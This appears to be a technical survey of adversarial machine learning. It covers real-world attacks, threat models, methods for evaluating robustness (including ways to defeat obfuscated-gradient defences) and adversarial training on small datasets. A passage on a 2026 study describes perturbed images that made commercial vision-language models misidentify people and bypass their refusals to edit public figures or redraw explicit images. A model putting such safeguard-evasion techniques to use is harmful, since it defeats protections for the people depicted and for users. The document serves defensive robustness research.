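Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argue in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* that real attackers use much simpler methods than those in research papers. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on harm from AI, and found no incident that involved adversarial examples or gradients.

They also studied the commercial phishing detector whose attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images. Most of the pages that left the detector uncertain were simply unlike anything in its training set. A defender with little data therefore has reason to collect more varied examples as well as to train against computed attacks.

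Real systems also contain more than one model. Facebook's spam detection has several layers, and Apruzzese and colleagues explain that an attacker has to get past all of them. The first layers block large-scale attacks, including those that rely on many queries. Few events reach the last layer, where deep learning is most useful. The system also does not respond immediately, which makes it hard for an attacker to learn from each attempt.

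Skilled attackers can also succeed without gradients. In a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past a black-box detector, the winning team needed 320 queries and the third-placed team 608, and both relied only on their knowledge of the field. The winners were the last to submit, so their query count may leave out much of the work.

This evidence would miss fully successful attacks, because the researchers looked at pages that the detector classified with low confidence, and such attacks would have made it classify the page as harmless with high confidence. An incident database would also omit attacks that nobody noticed. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot yet prove their claim.

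*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) similarly argues that gradient attacks are impractical against systems that detect network intrusions. Outsiders cannot access the gradients, the systems are not designed to be queried, and the features depend on one another, so an attacker cannot change them freely. Changes that require no knowledge of the model are the more realistic threat.

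An attacker can find a model's weaknesses without computing gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) describes an attacker who makes random changes and keeps the best one. This search is less efficient than following a gradient, but it can exploit the same weaknesses. A defender can therefore learn something from a gradient attack even if no real attacker would run it.

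Defences against small perturbations could not have stopped some documented attacks. Raff and colleagues describe fraudsters who used stolen photographs and deepfakes to pass face recognition at a Chinese government tax office and obtained $77 million. They suggest that the office could have prevented much of this by registering people in person and giving them cryptographic keys. Another of their cases is much closer to the research setting. Outsiders built a copy of Proofpoint's spam filter from information the filter left in emails, then prepared messages that got past the original.

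### How prepared companies are

Few companies have prepared for attacks on their models. In a 2020 study by Siva Kumar and colleagues, cited by Raff and colleagues, only six of 28 companies in 11 industries were ready to assign staff to building robust models. *The Practical Divide between Adversarial ML Research and Security Practice* (Anderson, 2021) refers to a survey in which almost 90% of companies and government bodies said they were not equipped to protect their models. Apruzzese and colleagues attribute the low priority to practitioners mostly seeing attackers succeed with simple tactics.

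The 2023 survey by Grosse and colleagues was larger, with 271 participants, and covered access instead of attitudes. The anonymous, 43-question survey ran from April to July. About half of the participants had models in production, and 15.5% worked in healthcare. Participants who knew more about AI security did not report tighter access. The percentages are rough because the researchers recruited through social media, online communities and personal contacts, and 70 participants left some questions unanswered. The percentages also cover only what outsiders can officially do, so the share of models exposed to employees or intruders could be higher.

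### Altered images that fooled commercial models

The best evidence that computed perturbations matter in practice comes from *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, May 2026). The researchers used PGD on public image models, usually with a budget of 8/255, to make one picture register as another. They then gave the altered pictures to commercial vision-language models, which answer questions about images, without ever having seen those models' weights.

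| Test | Altered images | Success rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The model calls a photograph of a real historical event fake | 8, with five attempts each | 37.5% (Claude Opus 4.6) to 100% (Gemini 3 Pro Image Preview) |
| The model takes a public figure for another person chosen by the attacker | 90 | 22.2% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) to 54.4% (Grok 4.2) |
| The model fails to recognise the public figure | 90 | 84.4% to 95.6% |
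| The model edits a picture of a public figure, which it otherwise refuses to do | 100 | 86% (Gemini 3 Pro Image Preview) |
| The model redraws a sexually explicit image, which it otherwise refuses to do | 100 | 70% to 100% |

Their headline range of 22% to 100% covers the tests on identity and explicit images. GPT 5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 are missing from the identity tests because they refuse to name people in pictures. This simple rule blocks the attack without making the models more robust.

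The attack has limits. Images with prominent text were harder to use, because the models could often read it. To disguise a box of acne medicine that causes birth defects, Zhang and colleagues had to raise the budget to 32/255. At that budget, five of the six models said in every attempt that the drug was safe in pregnancy. They also chose the pictures by hand, and they report no criminal use of the method. But they used a basic attack, and a real attacker could test many versions privately and publish only one that works.

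Zhang and colleagues agree with the sceptics that attackers often have simpler methods, but argue that small perturbations become useful when a person sees the same image as the model and trusts the model's answer. An attacker who wants to mislead that person cannot use an obvious sticker or a different picture. A defender should therefore ask whether anyone looks at the inputs and would object to a visible change. If nobody looks, a cruder attack will usually work. The insurer in the example has reason to worry about both kinds of attack, because most claims go straight to the model but an adjuster may check some of them later.

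The results matter for small datasets because the attack needs neither the target's weights nor, in principle, any queries to it. If the target was fine-tuned from a public model, that model is an obvious place to prepare the attack. However, Zhang and colleagues did not test small fine-tuned classifiers, so the reported success rates may not apply to them.

### Whether a pixel budget stands for anything real

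A per-pixel budget is only a rough way to keep changes too small for a person to notice. Zhang and colleagues note that changes of 4/255 or 8/255 can leave visible traces in high-resolution images.

Lorenz, Straßel and colleagues (2022) argued in *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* that AutoAttack at 8/255 is unrealistically strong because its changes are easy to detect. They trained a simple detector on each image's spatial frequencies, which measure how much of the image consists of fine or coarse patterns. On CIFAR-10, AutoAttack fooled an undefended network every time, but their best detector that used only the images caught every attack. Two other attacks, which look for a small change just sufficient to fool the network, also succeeded every time, and the same detector missed 43% of one and 53% of the other.

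This shows that an attack can be strong against a classifier and weak against a system that also checks its inputs. But the tests did not include an adaptive attack, one designed to fool the detector as well, so they do not show that the budget is harmless. If the test set was half clean and half attacked, the published scores imply that the detector flagged about 8% of clean images. At that rate, where one image in 100 is an attack, the detector would raise about eight false alarms for every correct one.

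Many realistic attacks do not fit a pixel budget of any size. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) already called it unclear how the standard threat model applies to deployed vision systems or to models in other fields. A more general approach is to define a set S(x) of all the inputs that an attacker could submit in place of x. A pixel budget is one way to define this set, and other attacks need other definitions:

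- A patch can change a small area completely. A sticker that covers 5% of a 224 by 224 image may turn 2,500 pixels from black to white. A pixel budget large enough to allow this would be 255/255, which would also let the attacker replace the rest of the picture.
- A rotation moves edges. A pixel next to an edge can switch from black to white when the picture turns by a few degrees, although the object is the same. The attacker chooses only an angle, so a tester can try the whole range in small steps.
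- Rewording a message changes its words and keeps its meaning. No simple distance between texts captures this, so someone has to check that the meaning has survived.
- Other attacks change features at a cost. Suppose a fraudster wants to make a card payment of €900. Reducing it to €300 costs €600 in lost proceeds, and a more plausible delivery address costs perhaps €20. The altered payment still earns €280, so it belongs in S(x). Changes that cost more than €900 do not.

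The cost-based definition follows Apruzzese and colleagues' advice to include the attacker's expenses and working time in threat models. It also suggests basing the model's decisions on features that are expensive to change, a defence that needs no extra training data. Adversarial training can work with any of these sets if the defender can search the set for harmful inputs, but a model trained on one set may fail on another.

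A pixel budget is a reasonable part of the threat model for the insurer's uploaded photographs. Patches and changes in position or lighting are more plausible for a camera on a production line, where an attacker could alter a part but not the image file. Testing the production-line model at 8/255 is still useful for comparing it with published models, but it is a poor measure of the risk from a real attacker.

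### What official texts require

NIST's draft of a new edition of its taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2026), can serve as a checklist for a threat model. It classifies attacks by the type of machine learning, the stage at which they happen, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The draft was published on 9 November 2026, with comments open until 18 December, and concentrates on agentic systems, which can take actions as well as give answers. It is meant to supply common terms for later standards. NIST describes its earlier taxonomy as voluntary guidance.

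Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to resist attempts by outsiders to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, this must include measures against adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make the model err. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, the requirement was due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing it to no later than December 2027 for most of these systems and August 2028 for AI in regulated products, so providers should check which date now applies. The article sets no perturbation budget or minimum robust accuracy, so a provider has to justify its own threat model and choose tests that match it.

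## Measuring robustness so that the result can be trusted

After choosing a threat model, a defender has to measure how well the trained model withstands the attacks in that threat model. High measured robust accuracy may mean that the model is robust, but the same figure can also result from an attack with the wrong step size, a bug in the code, or a defence that hides the gradients the attack relies on.

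Testers cannot compute robust accuracy exactly, because with the usual perturbation budgets this is NP-hard even for single-layer networks (*RobustBench*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2021). Random testing does not help much either. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) calculates that a million random trials have only a 0.1% chance of exposing a system that fails one time in a billion, whereas an attacker searches for the failure deliberately. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues, 2022) therefore recommends treating a new defence like an unproved theorem and assuming it does not work until the evaluation gives good reason to think otherwise.

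### A test procedure

Carlini and colleagues collected the mistakes they had seen into a checklist. Together with later tools, it suggests this order of work:

1. Clean baseline: measure clean accuracy with the model exactly as it will run. If the defence can refuse inputs, count how many clean ones it refuses.
2. PGD with many steps: use at least ten random starts, and keep doubling the number of steps until accuracy stops falling.
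3. AutoAttack: run all four attacks with their standard settings.
4. Attacks that do not use the model's gradients: include one that sees only the final label, and one that prepares its images on a similar model without the defence, such as the public model that the defender fine-tuned.
5. Adaptive attack: work out why the defence might have stopped the earlier attacks, and design one that gets around it.

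Step 2 matters because a short attack may stop too early, as the seven-step attack on Mądry and colleagues' network did. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, Carlini and colleagues expect attacks like PGD to need between 100 and 1,000 steps. That is practical on a small test set. With 200 images, 1,000 steps and ten starts, the attack needs two million forward-and-backward passes through the network, about as many as 40 epochs of ordinary training on CIFAR-10.

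An image counts as robust only if it survives every attack. Suppose PGD breaks 90 of 200 images, and a gradient-free attack breaks 60, including ten that PGD missed. Robust accuracy is then 50%, although PGD alone would give 55%. Those ten images are also a warning, because an attack that uses gradients should rarely miss what an attack without them can find.

### What AutoAttack adds

*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack so that attacks would not need tuning for each new defence. Two of its four attacks are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size. They start with steps of twice the perturbation budget, halve them when progress stalls, and resume from the best point so far. The third attack looks for the smallest change that alters the model's answer. The fourth, Square Attack,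 is a random search that uses the model's scores but no gradients. Each attack runs only on the images for which all earlier attacks failed.

Croce and Hein tested more than 50 models from 35 papers. In all but two cases, AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the paper had reported, and for 13 models the drop was more than ten points.

The two PGD versions differ in the loss they try to raise. One uses cross-entropy, the standard training loss, which fails on overconfident models because its gradient shrinks with the probability assigned to the wrong classes. Suppose the right class's raw score is 10 higher than that of its only rival, which gives the rival a probability of about 0.005%. If a developer multiplies every score by 20, the model's answers stay the same, but the lead grows to 200 and the rival's probability falls to about 10^−87. A computer using 32-bit numbers rounds this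 to zero, so the gradient vanishes and PGD has no direction to follow. The other version uses Croce and Hein's alternative loss, which divides the right class's lead by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores, so multiplying every score by the same factor does not change the loss.

Many small datasets have too few classes for this loss. A model that sorts parts into sound and defective produces only two scores, but the loss uses the third-highest score, and the version in AutoAttack needs four scores. For a two-class model, the tester can instead run PGD on the plain difference between the scores, whose gradient does not vanish merely because the model is confident.

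### Checks that expose a broken test

Several relationships must hold if the attacks work properly. The table follows the advice of Carlini and colleagues.

| Check | Result to expect |
| --- | --- |
| Raise the budget in stages to the full pixel range | Accuracy falls steadily and ends at zero |
| Compare PGD with the one-step FGSM | PGD gives lower accuracy |
| Double the number of PGD steps | Accuracy hardly changes |
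| Compare gradient-free attacks with PGD | They break few images that PGD missed |
| Try 100,000 random changes on each of about 100 images | They break no images that PGD missed |
| Attack the same model with the defence removed | Accuracy falls to nearly zero |

The first check works because an attacker with the full pixel range can replace a picture with one from another class. If accuracy stays above zero, the attack has failed. At perturbation limits of 128/255 or more, every image can become the same grey square, so accuracy on ten equally common classes can be at most 10%. But on a production line where 95% of parts are sound, a model that classifies the grey square as sound would still score 95%. Testers with unbalanced data should therefore check each class separately.

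Carlini and colleagues warn that a useless defence can pass all these checks. Zimmermann and colleagues test the attack more directly, by building in a known failure and checking whether the attack finds it. They take one clean image and sample altered versions of it, some well inside the budget and some at its edge. They then replace the defended network's last layer with one trained to put the inner versions in one class and the edge versions in another, so that every edge version is a known adversarial input for the clean image. They repeat this for many images and expect a sound attack to succeed on at least 95% of them, and clearly more often than random guessing. The test needs no extra labelled data, so it suits a defender who has little.

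Zimmermann and colleagues applied their test, which checks whether an attack finds planted failures, to the original evaluations of 13 published defences, and 11 of the evaluations failed. In one case, the attack found only 4% of the planted failures. The code had let batch normalisation, a component that rescales values inside the network, keep updating its statistics, so the model changed while the attack was running. After Zimmermann and colleagues fixed this and raised the number of attack steps from 20 to 75, the defence's robust accuracy fell from 60.15% to at most 1%. The test can miss other bugs. One evaluation that passed had attacked the model's predicted label instead of the true one, so the attack corrected some of the model's mistakes.

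### Obfuscated gradients and how to get around them

Some defences make gradients useless to an attacker without removing the adversarial inputs. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) calls these gradients obfuscated and traces them to three causes: operations with no usable derivative, randomness, and computations so long that the gradient vanishes or explodes.

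Rounding is a simple example of the first cause. Suppose a defence rounds every pixel to the nearest multiple of 32 before classification. A pixel value of 106 becomes 96. Raising it to 107 still gives 96, so the derivative is zero and PGD does not move it. But a budget of 8 lets the attacker raise the pixel to 114, which rounds to 128. The classifier's input then changes by 32, four times the budget, so the defence strengthens the attack on this pixel even though it blocks the gradient.

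The standard remedy is to run the defence unchanged in the forward pass and replace the awkward step with a smooth approximation in the backward pass. If g is the rounding step and f is the classifier, then g(x) is close to x, so the attacker can treat the derivative of g as 1:

∇ₓ f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f evaluated at g(x).

In the example, the attacker computes the gradient for the rounded image and applies it to the original pixel. This gradient is approximate, so the attack may need more steps. Athalye and colleagues found that the attack worked far less well or not at all when they used the approximation in the forward pass as well as the backward pass.

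A random defence requires a different remedy. If the model randomly resizes each image or switches off some of its units, a gradient computed from one random draw may not suit the next. The attacker therefore averages the gradients over several draws t:

∇ₓ E[f(t(x))] = E[∇ₓ f(t(x))].

Athalye and colleagues attacked a defence that randomly drops units inside the network, which its designers had tested only with a single-step attack. They averaged ten gradients at every step and corrected a numerical fault, which reduced the defence's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0% at a perturbation budget of about 8/255. Evaluators can check such an attack by fixing the randomness at one value. If the attack still fails, the problem lies in the attack and not in the defence's randomness.

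Gradients can also become misleading by accident. *Auto-ART* (2026) cites evidence that even TRADES, a well-established form of adversarial training, can mask gradients at certain batch sizes and learning rates. Defenders who try many settings on a small dataset should therefore repeat the checks on the model they select.

### Published defences that failed

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, whose creators claimed without proof that they resisted white-box attacks. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients; the exceptions were Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training and a variant of it. The researchers broke six of the seven completely and the other partially, always within the original paper's chosen budget.

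Later designers tried to test their defences against adaptive attacks, but their tests were often inadequate. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke 13 defences from leading conferences whose designers had attempted such tests. An evaluation labelled adaptive can therefore still miss an attack that breaks the defence. The researchers picked these defences as teaching examples, so the result does not mean that every defence of the period would have failed.

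Detectors are vulnerable too. Zhang and colleagues cite an early study in which attacks evaded all ten detection methods examined. In one case from Zimmermann and colleagues, the original attack had not targeted the detector. An attack designed to fool both the classifier and the detector reduced robust accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

### Scores that fell under a better attack

RobustBench, the public leaderboard run by Croce and colleagues, uses AutoAttack as its standard test. The leaderboard excludes models that have zero gradients, behave randomly or run an optimisation loop for each input, because AutoAttack is unreliable on them. An AutoAttack score alone is therefore not enough to show that such a model is robust.

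Some scores have proved too high, even among accepted models. RobustBench lists a model's AutoAttack result alongside the lowest robust accuracy anyone has demonstrated. Each of the three models in the table adds a component to an existing robust network. MeanSparse suppresses small variations in the network's internal features, and the third model adds a block based on differential equations.

| Model | AutoAttack | Best known attack | Original network |
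| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MeanSparse, first version | 75.28% | 73.10% | 73.71% |
| MeanSparse, second version | 72.08% | 68.94% | 71.07% |
| Stable Neural ODE | 71.28% | 64.20% | 66.56% |

Bunzel's count ranks the first entry as the most robust. Each addition seems to improve on the original network when tested with AutoAttack, but each model scores below the original network when tested with the better attack. This result removes the evidence that the additions help, but it does not prove that they do harm, because the original networks may not have faced equally tailored attacks.

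The successful attacks used standard methods. Against MeanSparse, the testers used AutoAttack's versions of PGD with an approximate backward pass. Against the third model, they generated adversarial images on the original network and then applied them to the defended one. A defender who adds a component to a downloaded model can run both tests.

AutoAttack now raises a flag if Square Attack lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient attacks have finished. For one older model, Square Attack lowered it by more than ten points, and restarting Square Attack 30 times reduced it further, from 18.50% to 7.40%. The original paper had reported 52.4%. On a test set of 200 images, each image accounts for 0.5 points, so a single image that only Square Attack breaks will trigger the flag. The tester should then examine that image to find out why the gradient attacks missed it.

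A standard attack can overstate a defence's robustness if it optimises the wrong objective. Some defences give the model a second, "dummy" version of every class and train it to put attacked images there. The model may classify a picture of a cat as "cat" or "dummy cat", and the system reports both as cat. AutoAttack searches for a change to the image that makany other score exceed the one for "cat". Raising "dummy cat" achieves that, but the final answer is still correct. In *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)*, Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026) designed an attack that lowers both scores together. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, it reduced the robust accuracy of one such defence from 58.61% under AutoAttack to 29.52%. A 100-step version had already reached 32.01%, so the improvement came mainly from the new objective rather than from more computation.

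Safeguards for language models showed the same pattern. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) broke 12 defences, most of which had allowed almost no successful attacks in their original evaluations.

### Small test sets

A defender with 2,000 labelled images may be able to spare only 200 for testing. Even with a perfect attack, the result then depends on which images happen to be in the test set. For a measured accuracy p on n independent images, the approximate 95% interval is

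p ± 1.96 · √(p(1 − p)/n).

At a robust accuracy of 50%, where the interval is widest, this gives:

| Test images | 95% interval |
| --- | --- |
| 100 | ±9.8 points |
| 200 | ±6.9 points |
| 500 | ±4.4 points |
| 1,000 | ±3.1 points |
| 10,000 | ±1.0 point |

Halving the width of a confidence interval takes four times as many images. Researchers with plenty of data often accept a margin of error of about three percentage points to save computing time. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026), for example, reports AutoAttack results on 1,024 images.

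The interval accounts only for sampling error. If the attack is weak, the whole interval is too high. It is also too narrow if the images are not independent. Two hundred scans from 50 patients contain less information than 200 scans from 200 patients. All of a patient's scans should be in either the training set or the test set.

Comparing two models is easier than measuring either one precisely, provided that both face the same images and the tester attacks each model afresh. Suppose model A withstands attack on 108 of 200 images (54%) and model B on 96 (48%). If the results came from separate test sets, the difference of 6 points would have an interval of about ±10 points, and the comparison would be inconclusive. With the same images, the tester can count where the models disagree:

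| | B correct under attack | B wrong under attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A correct under attack | 92 | 16 |
| A wrong under attack | 4 | 88 |

The 180 images on which the models agree don't help show which is better. Of the other 20, A does better on 16 and B on 4. If the models were equally robust, a split at least this uneven would occur only about 1% of the time (McNemar's test). The interval for the difference shrinks to about ±4.3 points. How much it shrinks depends on how often the models agree. If A had done better on 50 images and B on 38, the difference would still be 6 points, but the interval would be about ±9 and the result could easily be due to chance.

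This comparison applies to two particular trained models. To claim that one training method is better than another, the defender should also repeat the training with different random seeds, since results can vary as much between runs as between methods.

### Choosing a checkpoint without using the test set

During training, developers save copies of the model, called checkpoints, and later keep the best one. This choice matters more than in ordinary training because robust accuracy on new images can fall as training continues. If developers use the test set to choose the checkpoint, the reported accuracy will be too high.

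Suppose 20 checkpoints all have a true robust accuracy of 50%, and their errors on 200 test images are independent. The best of them will score about 56.6% on average, by luck. With 10,000 images, picking the best checkpoint would add less than one point. Real checkpoints from one training run make many of the same mistakes, so the bias is smaller, but it always inflates the score. Choosing the training budget, the learning rate or the defence itself on the test set has the same effect.

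The remedy is a separate validation set. The developer can use 1,500 of the 2,000 images for training, 200 for choosing the checkpoint with a fairly quick PGD attack, and 300 for a final test with the full procedure, which gives an interval of about ±5.7 points. Alternatively, the developer can use five-fold cross-validation, training five models, each on four-fifths of the data, and testing each on the remaining fifth. Every image is then tested once, and the interval narrows to about ±2.2 points, or slightly more because the models share training data. Each model still needs its own validation images, taken from its four-fifths. Training takes five times as much compute, and the result measures the training method rather than the specific model deployed.

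Athalye and colleagues compare the final adaptive attack to a test set. If the defender changes the defence after seeing the attack succeed, someone has to design a new attack against the changed defence rather than just rerun the old one.

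## Adversarial training on a small dataset

Adversarial training is one of the few defences that have held up against adaptive attacks. It needs no data beyond the labelled training set, so it is the natural first defence to try when data are scarce. However, it overfits small datasets badly.

### The objective and the training loop

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss on the training images small. Adversarial training looks for weights that keep the loss small after an attacker has altered every image:

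min over θ of (1/n) Σᵢ [ max over ‖δᵢ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, xᵢ + δᵢ, yᵢ) ].

Here δᵢ is the change to image i. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem and the outer minimum is the developer's. No practical method solves the inner problem exactly for a large network, so the developer approximates it with PGD and alternates between attacking and training:

1. Draw a batch of labelled images and apply the usual random crops and flips.
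2. Run PGD on each image, from one random start, against the current weights, which stay fixed during the attack.
3. Compute the loss on the attacked images, using their original labels.
4. Update the weights once to lower that loss, discard the attacked images and go on to the next batch.

The attack has to use the model's current weights, because images that fooled the model ten epochs (passes through the training set) ago may no longer fool it. Mądry and colleagues explain that one random start per image is enough, since each image gets a new one in the next epoch.

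Step 4 treats the attacked images as fixed, although changing the weights would also change the best attack. Danskin's theorem justifies this for smooth functions. It shows that, at the exact worst-case image, the gradient computed with the image held fixed is also the gradient of the worst-case loss. The theorem does not strictly apply here, because neural networks have kinks and PGD finds only an approximate maximum. In Mądry and colleagues' experiments, the loss on attacked training images still fell steadily.

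The attack accounts for most of the computation. With ten PGD steps, each update takes about eleven times as much computation, so training on 1,500 images for 200 epochs takes 3.3 million forward-and-backward passes instead of 300,000. Repeating the training for five cross-validation folds and three random seeds takes about 50 million passes, as many as 1,000 epochs of ordinary training on CIFAR-10. The factor of eleven is the same for a larger model, but each pass takes more computation.

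In *Scaling Adversarial Training via Data Selection*, Ye, Wang and Bhandare (2025) attacked only a quarter of each batch, mostly images close to the decision boundary, to save computation. On CIFAR-10, this cut training time by 22%, from 256 to 199 minutes. Robust accuracy under 40-step PGD was 40.25%, compared with 38.02% when they attacked every image. However, the attack may have been too weak, because it left their undefended network with 11.55% accuracy when it should have left almost none. For a dataset of 1,500 images, the time saved hardly justifies the risk that the method is less robust than these results suggest.

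### Choosing the balance with TRADES

TRADES, introduced in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019), adds a setting to plain adversarial training that controls how much clean accuracy to give up. It splits the robust error into natural error (images the model gets wrong without any attack) and boundary error (images it gets right, but which lie so close to the decision boundary that an attack within the budget changes the answer). A model with 85% clean accuracy and 50% robust accuracy has a natural error of 15% and a boundary error of 35%.

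The TRADES loss has one term for each. In the notation of *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020), it is

CE(p(x), y) + β · KL(p(x′) ‖ p(x)),

where p(x) is the list of class probabilities that the model gives for image x, and CE is the cross-entropy loss on the clean image. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the probabilities differ between the attacked image x′ and the clean one. The attacker runs a few PGD steps to make that difference as large as possible.

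Consider two models on one image in a two-class problem:

| | Confident model | Steady model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Probability of the right class, clean image | 90% | 70% |
| Probability of the right class, attacked image | 60% | 65% |
| Cross-entropy term | 0.105 | 0.357 |
| KL term | 0.311 | 0.006 |
| Total loss with β = 0.5 | 0.261 | 0.360 |
| Total loss with β = 6 | 1.973 | 0.391 |

With β below about 0.8, the confident model has the lower loss. Above that, the steady model does, even though it is less confident on the clean image. The KL term does not use the label, so it does not penalise a model that gives the same wrong output on the clean and perturbed images. It can therefore also be used on unlabelled images.

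Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Alignment*, compared plain adversarial training with TRADES on CIFAR-10, using a ResNet-18, a fairly small image classifier. TRADES raised robust accuracy under AutoAttack from 46.74% to 47.62% but lowered clean accuracy from 82.92% to 79.67%. Gaining 0.88 points of robust accuracy is worth losing 3.25 points of clean accuracy only if attacks are common or very damaging.

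### Robust overfitting

Adversarial training can make a model less robust on new images if it runs too long. Ordinary deep learning usually doesn't have this problem, because accuracy on new images keeps improving or levels off. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) trained a wide residual network on CIFAR-10 against ten-step PGD for 200 epochs, dividing the learning rate by ten after epochs 100 and 150. Robust accuracy on test images reached 56.8% shortly after the first cut, then declined to 48.6% by the end, while robust loss on the training images kept falling.

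Clean accuracy on test images rose from 86.1% to 86.6% over the same period, so a developer who monitored only this measure would have kept the worse model.

Rice and colleagues found the same decline on every dataset they tried:

| Dataset | Budget | Robust accuracy, best checkpoint | Robust accuracy, end of training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SVHN | 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% |
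| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% |

The ImageNet figures come from continuing to train a published model, and they fluctuated a lot. Even so, the problem occurred with more than a million training images. On SVHN, the decline began before the first cut in the learning rate. Rice and colleagues did not test datasets of one or two thousand images, but a network can memorise such small datasets much faster, so the decline will probably start earlier.

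The simplest remedy is early stopping, which means measuring robust accuracy on held-out images during training and keeping the best checkpoint. Rice and colleagues used 1,000 held-out CIFAR-10 images this way and obtained a ResNet-18 with 53.1% robust accuracy on the test set. Selecting the checkpoint on the test set itself would have given 53.3%.

Early stopping also explained much of the apparent progress since Mądry and colleagues' work. TRADES had a reported robust accuracy of 56.6%, which seemed a large improvement on plain adversarial training. Most of that advantage came from comparing a TRADES checkpoint saved soon after the first cut in the learning rate with a plain model trained for too long. When Rice and colleagues ran TRADES to the end, its robust accuracy dropped to 49.4%. When they stopped plain adversarial training at its best point and tested it with the same attack used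 in the TRADES experiments, it scored 57.7%.

Shrinking the network is not a good remedy, because wider networks had higher robust accuracy at their best checkpoints, although their accuracy also declined afterwards. This fits the earlier conclusion that size alone does not make a large model fragile.

### Proposed causes, and the remedies that hold up

Wei, Guo and Wang (2025) propose in *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* that the model first learns features that several classes share, and later abandons them. For example, cars and trucks both have wheels, which help the model rule out birds, frogs and the other animals in CIFAR-10, even under attack. But wheels also raise the score for "truck" on a picture that is labelled 100% car. Once the loss is fairly low, the easiest way to reduce it further is to ignore wheels and rely on something only cars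 have, such as the shape of the roof. Relying on such features works on the training images, which the model has memorised, but fails on new ones.

Wei and colleagues measured how much the network relied on the same features for different classes. The overlap grew until the most robust checkpoint, at epoch 108 of 200, and then shrank. The decline was mild at a perturbation budget of 2/255 and worse at larger budgets, up to 8/255.

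The idea would explain why soft labels help. In knowledge distillation, a second network (the teacher) supplies labels such as "90% car, 8% truck", which do not penalize the model for using features that cars and trucks share, such as wheels. Wei and colleagues cite a rise in robust accuracy from 41% to 48% on CIFAR-10 with this method. Their evidence is mostly correlational, though, and the explanation cannot cover every case. If a model only sorts parts into sound and defective, a feature common to both classes does not help to tell them apart.

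Rice and colleagues tried the usual remedies for overfitting on a ResNet-18, including cutout, which hides a random patch of each image, and mixup, which blends pairs of images and their labels.

| Remedy | Robust accuracy, best checkpoint | Robust accuracy, final model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Early stopping | 53.3% | 53.1% |
| Weight decay, best setting | 53.6% | 44.8% |
| Cutout | 53.3% | 51.2% |
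| Mixup | 53.7% | 50.9% |

Augmentation reduced the decline, but no method in the table clearly improved on early stopping. Settings strong enough to prevent overfitting also made the model worse overall.

Later methods have gained a few points. Weight averaging keeps a running average of the weights alongside the weights in training, and deploys the average. After every update,

average ← 0.999 × average + 0.001 × current weights.

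Adversarial weight perturbation perturbs the weights as well as the images. Before each update, it moves the weights slightly in the direction that raises the loss, computes the gradient there, and applies that gradient to the original weights. This steers training towards flat regions of the loss surface, where small changes to the weights have less effect on the loss.

Wang and colleagues collected AutoAttack results for such methods on CIFAR-10. Every network in the table except the first is a close variant of ResNet-18.

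| Method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain adversarial training, best checkpoint | 82.92% | 46.74% |
| Weight averaging | 83.50% | 49.89% |
| Distillation with weight averaging | 84.06% | 49.82% |
| Adversarial weight perturbation | 81.11% | 50.09% |
| ReBAT, a 2023 method that includes weight averaging | 82.09% | 50.72% |
| Wang and colleagues' method, added to ReBAT | 82.76% | 51.65% |
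| GAIRAT, extra weight on images near the decision boundary | 78.70% | 37.70% |

Some of these figures come from the original papers, so differences of less than a point mean little. Weight averaging looks like the most efficient method, because it added about three points of robust accuracy with almost no extra computation. GAIRAT scored well below plain adversarial training, which is a reason to distrust schemes that reweight the training images unless AutoAttack confirms the benefit.

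The gain from weight averaging may be smaller with fewer images per class. On CIFAR-100, which has 500 training images per class compared with 5,000 in CIFAR-10, weight averaging raised robust accuracy only from 25.02% to 25.83%. ReBAT, a more elaborate method, reached 27.60%.

The decay rate of 0.999 also needs adjusting for a small dataset. At that rate, the average covers roughly the last 1,000 updates. With batches of 128 images, 1,000 updates take two and a half epochs on CIFAR-10 but 85 epochs on 1,500 images, so the average would still include weights from long before the best checkpoint. A rate of about 0.97 keeps the window at two and a half epochs.

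### What CIFAR-10's own images allow

RobustBench shows how far these improvements have taken models trained only on CIFAR-10's original 50,000 images. The table uses AutoAttack at 8/255.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| Mądry and colleagues | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Rice and colleagues, with early stopping | 85.34% | 53.42% |
| Gowal and colleagues (2020) | 85.29% | 57.14% |
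| Best since, published in 2024 | 86.10% | 58.09% |

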